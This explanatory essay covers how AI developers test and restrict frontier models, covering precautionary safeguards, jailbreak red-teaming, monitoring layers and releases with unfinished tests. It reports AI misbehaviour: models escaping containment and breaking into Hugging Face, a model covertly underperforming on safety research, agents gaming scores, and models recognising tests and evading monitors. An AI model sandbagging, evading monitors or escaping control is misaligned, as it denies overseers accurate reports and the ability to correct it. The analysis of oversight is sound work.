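Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, but the company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Settling that question takes longer as models get closer to a threshold. Anthropic therefore applied the level 3 safeguards and continued evaluating the model after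 the release.

Anthropic could do this only because the safeguards were ready. After releasing its previous model, it had decided to prepare them for the next one whether or not tests showed a need, and it paid outsiders to attack the safeguards while they protected the older model. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block certain kinds of help with biological weapons. A developer that starts building such filters only after its test results turn out ambiguous will still have to delay the release.

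A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, was confused about how a model that has reached level 3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. There was no difference for users at first. But Anthropic could drop the safeguards if later tests cleared Opus 4, and it did not have to say whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

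The company has since made this approach routine. In the test report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that once it has the safeguards required for crossing a threshold, it may examine in less detail whether a model crosses it, because the answer then matters less to the overall risk. This saves testers' time, but the public learns less about what the model can do.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

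In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Its discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's framework did not require the company to withhold the model, so the framework also had no rule for when the restriction should end.

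According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave model access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent and $125 per million they received. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

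In June Anthropic invited another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, to join its Claude Mythos preview. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the expansion would bring the total to around 200.

OpenAI had also initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. As thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos*, OpenAI was cautious because it did not know what the model might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The danger from Mythos Preview was much more specific, which made it easier to say what would have to change before a wider release. Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less risky model.

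### One model under two names

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was for approved users. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

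This design reduces the need for new evidence, because Anthropic can rely on its earlier tests of Opus 4.8 for the most sensitive requests. Anthropic still has to show that the classifiers flag the right requests. It made this easier in biology and chemistry by sending most requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked harmful. A filter this broad needs less testing than a precise one, because it doesn't have to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon. The drawback is that most of the researchers' harmless requests go to Opus 4.8 too. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner, and later narrowed the biology ones.

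Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards. The government's letter gave no specific details, so the episode is weak evidence about how good the safeguards were. Anthropic later restored access.

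The two versions still exist. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a general model with safeguards, while security teams and life scientists can apply for fewer restrictions through verification programmes. The programme for security teams has had three levels of access since October. In most of Anthropic's applications, flagged hacking questions still go to Opus 4.8, although the company now sells the newer Opus 5.5.

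### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI assumed the worst about Astra and also restricted who could use its most dangerous abilities. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. A model is at that level if it can do either of two things without human help:

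- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI tightened its internal controls on Astra at once, 25 days before it confirmed the classification on September 1. Astra had, for example, combined several flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer.

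OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The public could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits (working attacks on a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced hacking abilities first. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme that requires individuals to verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

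The table shows some of the safeguard results OpenAI published, with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to test them, supplied the results on hidden instructions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak attempts seeking hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused jailbreak attempts seeking the most dangerous biological help | 10.3% | 98.2% |
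| Refused biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless biology requests from SecureBio | 99% | 95.3% |
| Followed harmful hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Caused unintended harm in difficult workplace tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% |

For the first two rows, OpenAI used attacks designed to beat its earlier models, which makes Astra look better protected than it is. But OpenAI also ran these tests without the classifiers that guard the public product, so the results understate that product's protection. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, and about 17% of the requests it wanted refused still got through, though not all of the answers were equally dangerous.

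### The safeguards need evidence too

A developer can avoid having to prove that its model lacks a dangerous ability by assuming that it has one, but it must then prove that its safeguards work, which can take a lot of effort. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, not counting the computing used by the models that carried out the attacks. The red-teaming found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI then acted to block them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

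Even a high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a classifier also caught 95% of what got through (an invented figure), that chance would fall to about 4%, but it would still be 35% over 100 attempts. The developer therefore also has to notice the attacker and close the account early. A real attack would usually need many harmful answers, so it would be harder than this calculation assumes. But if the same trick defeats both layers, the classifier adds little. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training its biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

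Testing safeguards is still often a better use of scarce time than testing for dangerous abilities. A failed search for a dangerous ability gives the developer only weak evidence that the model lacks it, and nothing to fix. If testers break a safeguard, however, the developer can repair it and use the same attack to test the next model. Anthropic expected to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a new jailbreak.

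The evidence for trusted-user access also has to cover the vetting. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for an exploit to demonstrate a flaw, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. A criminal who gets through the identity check or steals an approved account gains most of that difference. OpenAI lists compromised accounts as a threat, but its refusal rates don't measure how well the vetting works.

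### Where assuming the worst stops helping

A developer can move a model up a level only if a higher level exists. With Opus 4, Anthropic still had to rule out level 4. OpenAI likewise had to judge whether Astra was Critical in biology. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four main tests, but the cutoffs were preliminary, and OpenAI set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. In hacking, Astra is already at Critical, the top level. If its successor is far more capable, OpenAI's framework will have no stricter category for it, and the company will have to work out from scratch whether its existing safeguards are enough.

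Vetting users also does little about a model that acts harmfully on its own. Even if a bank's security team is honest, the model could still attack a system outside its task. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger and added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it stops the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

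A narrow release reduces this danger somewhat, because the model runs fewer tasks and each customer can watch it more closely. But the developer's own staff usually start using the model before customers do. Anthropic recognised this with Mythos Preview and, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use.

### Leaks, favoured customers and pressure to widen

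The restrictions on access to Mythos Preview failed on the first day. A small group on the chat service Discord got in by guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, according to The Next Web. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when Bloomberg revealed the breach two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported. The group had apparently not used the model for cyberattacks.

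Leaks become more likely as more organisations get access. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The developer can still shut off leaked access once it finds out.

A developer that limits who can use a defensive tool also decides who is protected first. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on them could cause, and it estimated that for most of the 150 organisations added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a defensive tool, but it also gave some of the world's richest companies early use of the strongest model, partly free of charge, while smaller competitors and most countries had to wait.

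Organisations excluded from a limited release have good reasons to ask for access. Defenders without the model cannot use it to find flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic expected rival models with similar abilities before long. The developer also earns more from a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic moved quickly from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Its safeguards had improved by then, but Anthropic itself decided that they had improved enough.

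### A plan for widening access

A developer can resist some of this pressure by writing down, before the first user gets access, what it must learn before each expansion and what would make it reverse one. The table sketches such a plan, with illustrative numbers, for a model with strong hacking abilities.

| Stage | Users | Evidence needed first | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 organisations that maintain critical software | Tests of the model's own conduct; security checks on the organisations and their contractors | Someone without approval gains access |
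| 2 | Any security team that passes vetting | Review of 60 days of use in stage 1; test applicants with false identities fail the vetting | An approved user attacks an outside system |
| 3 | The public, with hacking help blocked | Outside testers search for universal jailbreaks for 20 working days and find none; staff keep up with monitoring alerts | A universal jailbreak that staff cannot block within 48 hours |

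Each stage produces evidence for the next, but only about the people in it. The developer learns little about what criminals will try in stage 3 from sixty days without incident among banks and software companies, so it needs red-teamers to imitate criminals.

Anthropic and OpenAI published parts of such a plan. Anthropic named the safeguards it needed before a general release but gave no measurable standard for them. It also did not say what it would do if a tester came close to a universal jailbreak, as testers at the AI Security Institute did. OpenAI said that access to Daybreak would expand in phases but did not give the conditions for each phase.

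A developer also needs a way to withdraw access from one group without disconnecting the rest. The US government's June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to shut out its American customers too.

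## Adding testing capacity and using cheaper tests

A developer that restricts a release still has to test the model before lifting the restrictions. If it has too few testers or too little time, it can add capacity or make do with cheaper tests. The table shows roughly how soon each measure helps and what it costs.

| Measure | When it starts to help | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hire specialists | After months of recruiting and training | Salaries, and the time of the staff who train them |
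| Contract outside testers | Within days if they have suitable tests and a signed agreement; otherwise weeks or months | Fees or free use of the model, and staff time to set up secure access |
| Reserve computing power | At once, if the developer takes it from its other work | Slower training, or less capacity for customers |
| Test during training | Weeks before launch, if planned early | Repeat tests on the final version |
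| Automate | Within hours or days, if a good test exists | Computing power, and people to check the results |
| Reuse evidence from an earlier model | Within days | Less certainty about the new model |
| Concentrate on the worst harms | At once | Thinner testing of everything else |

### Testers and computing power

Hiring rarely helps with a launch that is a month away, and at first it can slow testing because experienced staff have to train the newcomers. Contractors add capacity faster. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish. A developer that buys more testing on these terms gets more evidence for its own launch decision but controls how much of that evidence the public sees.

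The four agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 give outside evaluators much more than access to a finished model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the firms can get saved versions of models, source code, training data and access to the monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will study models during training, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. But evaluators are so scarce that one developer's contract may take them away from another, unless the firms use the money to hire and train more people.

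A shortage of computing power is the easiest to fix, because the developer already controls the supply. Testers told Axios that they shared a capped connection. They could have run larger tests immediately if the developer had given each group its own connection with a higher limit, though they would still have needed time to interpret the results.

### Which tests to start first

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, explains why some tests can wait longer than others. People with few resources usually need wide access to a model before they can misuse it on a large scale, so a developer can test for such misuse closer to release. But a model could cause harm during development if it acts on its own, deceives its testers or is stolen by a sophisticated attacker. A developer short of testers should therefore consider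 how soon each harm could occur as well as how bad it would be.

Developers can also save specialists' time by screening out models that clearly don't need a full assessment. Some exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computation, unless the model has a specialised ability, such as working with biological sequences.

Testing during training gives earlier warning. Staff can track benchmark scores, or how well the model predicts scientific text, and investigate any sudden jump. They should also investigate unexpectedly low scores, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Some developers are trying to assess a saved version thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that later versions have not changed much. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. Early testing still gives testers debugged tests for the final model,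 but they have to rerun the most important ones.

### From quick comparisons to simulated attacks

The Forum describes three kinds of assessment. A developer can start with the cheapest and move to a more expensive one when the cheaper one cannot settle the question.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. It uses mostly automated benchmarks and takes days. It can show that the new model is less capable than a model judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as a model made safe by safeguards that the new model will also have.

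A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model could provide a particular ability whose absence currently stops most attackers. For example, if experts think that novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model could supply those skills. They often compare its answers with human experts' answers, and use a version of the model that refuses less. For a model near a threshold, this takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

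A threat simulation assessment covers a large part of an attack. Testers might ask novices to attempt safe substitutes for the real steps, let half the novices use the model, and compare the two groups' success rates. This gives the most direct evidence of the three, because it does not depend on experts having identified the right bottleneck. It is also extremely expensive. The Forum suggests that developers might run such studies periodically to estimate the risk from AI in general, and apply the results to representative models.

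OpenAI has used a cheaper method that falls between the last two. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of each model that did not refuse requests, and to score how much the model would help a novice. This avoids recruiting and supervising novices, but experts can misjudge what a novice would find difficult.

A developer that waits for each result before preparing the next test can run out of time. If it learns from a bottleneck assessment a week before launch that it needs a simulation, it will have to delay the release, restrict it or assume the worst. A developer that expects a large jump in a model's ability should start preparing the expensive tests before it has results from the cheaper ones. The Forum also notes that developers often run different kinds of test in parallel.

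### When an older model's results still apply

A developer can avoid building a new test by running last year's test on a new model. This still produces new evidence, provided the test is hard enough. If the developer reuses last year's result instead, it has to assume that the new model resembles the old one in every way that matters.

Comparing a new model with a thoroughly tested one, instead of repeating the full tests, is reasonable if the new model is a smaller, cheaper version that scores lower on all the relevant benchmarks and has no new abilities or tools. Testers should use the same prompting methods for both models and check that low scores do not just reflect refusals. The comparison can be rough if both models are far below the danger threshold, since even a large error would not hide a dangerous ability, but close to the threshold a gain of a few points could matter.

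A comparison fails most obviously when a model has new abilities. A model might score below the best models on general benchmarks and still be more useful in a laboratory because it can work with a new kind of input, such as video. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. In limited internal use, it failed in ways existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and started monitoring whole sessions before restoring limited access.

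Test results can also become outdated without any change to the model. Somebody may release software that lets the model complete a step it used to fail, and users often find better ways to prompt it in the months after its release. The Forum therefore suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

Small improvements are harder to notice. Suppose a developer lets a model skip detailed tests if it scores no more than 3 points above its predecessor, and that experts start to worry at 48 points. The first model scores 40 and passes a detailed assessment. The next three score 43, 46 and 49. Each is only 3 points better than the one before, so the developer tests none of them in detail, even though the last scores above 48. The developer could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one it tested in detail, and by requiring a fresh assessment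 after a fixed time. According to the Forum, many developers set such triggers in advance.

Sometimes the step from one model to the next is too large for any comparison to be reliable. The UK's AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the Astra models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, so the test did not show whether they could have broken in from outside. Even so, Sol's failures would have been poor evidence that Astra was safe.

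### OpenAI's monitoring and the 30-minute rule

Monitoring is a part of safety assurance where computing power can replace much of the human work. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the break-in at Hugging Face began in hacking tests where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

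The expanded system has several automated layers, which use more computing power as they narrow down the cases:

- Small classifiers scan the model's internal activity for warning signs.
- An AI reviewer reads the recent reasoning and actions in the cases they flag.
- An AI investigator reconstructs what happened in the cases that still look suspicious.
- For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the model's activity with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

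OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, which helps the company find what they miss. It sends activity from its most advanced reinforcement learning runs straight to the reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. The Next Web reported that this percentage does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing, and that the company did not disclose how much of the total it monitors. If, hypothetically, monitored work made up a quarter of the total, monitoring would add about 5% to OpenAI's compute use.

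When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models first escaped and more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew the incident in detail. There is better evidence from September, when its monitors caught a new escape within 15 minutes.

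If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule settles in advance what happens when reviewers have too much to do. If five such alerts arrive together and the staff can clear only two in half an hour, the other three jobs should pause. Without the rule, those jobs could keep running while their alerts waited in a queue. The shortage then delays research, just as a broken generator at a nuclear plant eventually stops the plant from producing electricity. Researchers whose jobs keep stopping have a reason to ask for more reviewers or more accurate monitors.

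The rule covers only the most serious alerts, so milder ones can still pile up. A company in a hurry could also classify fewer alerts as serious, or its staff could dismiss real ones too quickly. An outside reviewer could check for this by reading a sample of the dismissed alerts and comparing the number of serious alerts from month to month.

### How much safety research AI can do

AI can already do some of the work of improving a model's safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five AI agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one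 chip, looked at the score and tried again.

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten problems, even on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on larger models. The study gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost roughly $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

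The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. They excluded these attempts but warned that a model trying harder to evade detection might do worse.

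The main limitation for a developer short of testing capacity is that the agents needed good benchmarks. When they had only one, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. If no benchmark exists for a problem, the agents have nothing to improve against. They can help a developer fix a known failure quickly, but they do not identify failures the developer has overlooked, and the repaired model needs testing again.

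Judging which safety research is worth doing requires a different skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal, and tested whether AI models would choose the same one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

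With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also calculated that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models used little computing power. People might do better with more time, and models with more computing power. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although they were among the best models on general tests of multi-step work.

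A developer that relies on AI for safety work also has to check that the model is making a proper effort. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI experiment that gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on a model's abilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and 16% in the other. In most of the internal sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to do less, and monitors did not flag it as misaligned. Marcus Williams, also quoted there, saw no evidence of a strategy and thought the model might find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. Whatever the cause, the developer would get less safety work than it thought. Using the same model to check the results would add capacity but not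 independence, as happened when Boeing's own employees did the regulator's checks.

### What more resources cannot supply

Developers can run out of useful tests even if they have plenty of money and staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. A larger team might have built the test faster, but would still have had to guess how hard it needed to be.

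Models are also getting better at recognising tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's test report as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This can make tests either overstate or understate misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. To the researchers' surprise, these models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped to rank the models, because those that scored better tended to behave better in use, but the scores were a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave.

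Monitors that read a model's reasoning may be losing some of their value too. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. But researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in how developers train models could weaken this advantage. In some of OpenAI's tests, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did.

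Running more tests does not solve these problems if all the tests have the same flaw. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If five such tests miss it for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose half of each test's misses occur because the model realises it is being tested and behaves well, and that when it recognises one test, it recognises them all. The chance that all five miss it is then about 10%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

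OpenAI's methods partly share this flaw. Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model and simulates the responses of any tools the model uses. The tasks are realistic, but the model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses and recognise that it is being tested. Monitoring the model in real use largely avoids this problem. However, monitors miss some failures, rare ones may take a long time to appear, and the model may have done real harm by then.

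A developer with money for one more test should look for one that would fail for a different reason than its existing tests. The layers of a monitoring system should also fail for different reasons. OpenAI's AI reviewer and investigator both rely partly on the model's written reasoning, so a model that reveals less there could get past both. The first layer examines the model's internal activity instead, but OpenAI is still studying whether it can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and doesn't use it on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Network records are especially valuable for those runs because they show where a model connected, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

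## Releasing with known gaps in the testing

A developer that cannot find more testers, and will not delay or restrict a release any further, can still go ahead with some tests unfinished. This is sometimes reasonable. If the missing test concerns a minor harm, or the model barely differs from one already on sale, waiting may hurt users more than the test would help them. But the developer has to know which tests it is leaving out, and someone has to be able to check later whether it finished them.

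### Three ways to launch with two tests missing

Suppose a developer's rules require ten tests and its staff have finished eight by launch day. The developer can record the two missing tests and have a named person accept the risk, change its rules to require only eight, or launch without recording the gap. Customers get the same model in each case and see the same eight results.

The differences appear later. If someone accepted the risk, the original standard still applies, and colleagues can ask when the last two tests will be finished. If the developer changed its rules, it no longer has to run those tests on this model or any later one. If nobody recorded the gap, staff may come to believe that the model passed all ten tests and rely on that belief when they compare the next model with it.

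An organisation can admit a lapse and lower its standard at the same time. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It found, among other things, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations to six months. It had a good reason for the extension, since the shorter interval had pushed staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

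To tell a sensible revision from a convenient one, it helps to ask whether the developer would still have changed the rule if it could have met it. Anthropic adopts a similar principle in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which says the company will try not to weaken a published safety goal simply because it cannot achieve it. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can check whether it changed the rule before or after failing to meet it, and whether it offered anything in return.

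### A sample acceptance record

The record below is for a fictional model, Heron 3, which reads and answers business email. Testers planned 3,000 attempts to take control of it through instructions hidden in incoming messages, but finished only 1,200.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing tests | 1,800 of the 3,000 planned attempts. The first 1,200 all failed to take control. |
| Reason | The simulated mail server broke, and repairs took nine days. |
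| Worst plausible result | An attacker's email makes Heron 3 send out a customer's confidential files. Up to 1 malicious email in 400 might succeed, compared with the planned limit of 1 in 1,000. |
| Accepted by | Dana Reyes, chief operating officer, on March 3. The head of testing advised waiting. |
| Interim safeguards | Only 20 customers get access. A person must approve every outgoing message. |
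| Date for finishing | March 24. If the tests are still unfinished, Heron 3 stops reading email from outside the customer's company. |
| Triggers for withdrawal | One confirmed leak, or one success in the remaining 1,800 attempts. |

The reason for the gap determines whether the deadline makes sense. Staff can repair a mail server in nine days. But if Heron 3 had recognised that it was being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in Apollo's tests, three more weeks of the same tests would have been little use.

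Under "worst plausible result", the developer should describe what the missing tests might have found. Writing "low risk" there would assume the answer the tests were supposed to provide. The interim safeguards also have to address the same danger. For example, human approval of outgoing messages can stop a leak, but a filter for biology questions can't.

The most important part of the deadline is the consequence of missing it. Heron 3 automatically loses a function if the developer misses the deadline, so the company cannot keep the function just by being slow. The US Army's get-well plans attach funding to unfinished work for a similar purpose.

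Companies' published rules include parts of such a record. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. Those conditions could serve as triggers for withdrawing the model. For models that need safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also calls for a report on the residual risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy cases where it departed from the safeguards it had described. None of these commitments includes a date for finishing missing tests.

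### When testing after release helps

The number of failures that occur before the developer acts is roughly:

failure rate × sessions per day × days until the developer acts

Suppose an untested fault affects 1 session in 100,000, and the developer needs 14 days to finish the test and fix the fault. In that time, it would cause about 1,400 failures in a product with 10 million sessions a day, but only one or two in a product with 10,000. The severity of each failure also matters, because the developer can correct a wrong invoice and apologise but can't undo the exposure of a patient's medical records.

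Testing after release can remedy the gaps when the developer can limit use in the meantime, change or withdraw the model, and undo most of the harm. It is a poor remedy for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall. Users could also remove such a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. OpenAI says that its tests should reflect the access attackers will have, for example by including fine-tuning if it plans to let people download the model. A developer has to do this testing before it publishes the model, when it can still decide to keep the model private.

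Later testing is also a poor remedy for the most serious harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if, among other criteria, its severe harms would be immediate or infeasible to remedy. A test finished after release may therefore come too late for the biological, hacking and self-improvement risks that OpenAI tracks, though it could still prevent a second disaster.

Companies sometimes rely on monitoring after release because testing beforehand works badly. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their ability to manipulate people politically, and said it would rely on its usage rules and on watching for violations. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous safety researcher who found this reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to test in advance. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute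 for AI, called the change a mistake. Monitoring may well catch a propaganda campaign that lasts for months, but if it does so after an election, people have already voted. OpenAI's governance framework now covers harmful manipulation, though the company still thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it.

Anthropic (2026) describes supporting a large laboratory trial of biological risk, and says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A developer that promises to finish a trial like this after release may get a result about a model that most customers no longer use, though the result can still serve as a baseline for newer models.

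### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after its safety team had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said some of the team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party.

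A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the schedule was "squeezed". The team had practised for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that there would be little time to analyse them. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, and said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

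OpenAI also had a fallback plan to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if tests of the new version found something alarming. This was a sensible precaution because it let the company reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But the plan depended on hurried tests revealing a clear problem, and a subtle one might have taken longer than a week to find and interpret.

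Employees expected the model to pass the tests, and the account does not identify any danger that the team missed. The account is better evidence about the company's priorities than about the model. OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future, but less than a year later the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing time.

### Safety reports that come late or not at all

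OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. This is reasonable if an older, thoroughly tested model can already do everything the new one can. But the company itself decides which models count as frontier models and therefore need a report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used such definitions as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. Other companies had published their reports months after releasing the models.

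In a later, milder case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 with a long test report, but did not publish its separate report on sabotage risk until February 10. It had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not explain the delay when it announced the report. It described the document as the external version of a report it had prepared, so staff may have finished the analysis before the launch. Even so, customers deciding whether to use the model in its first five days did not have the report.

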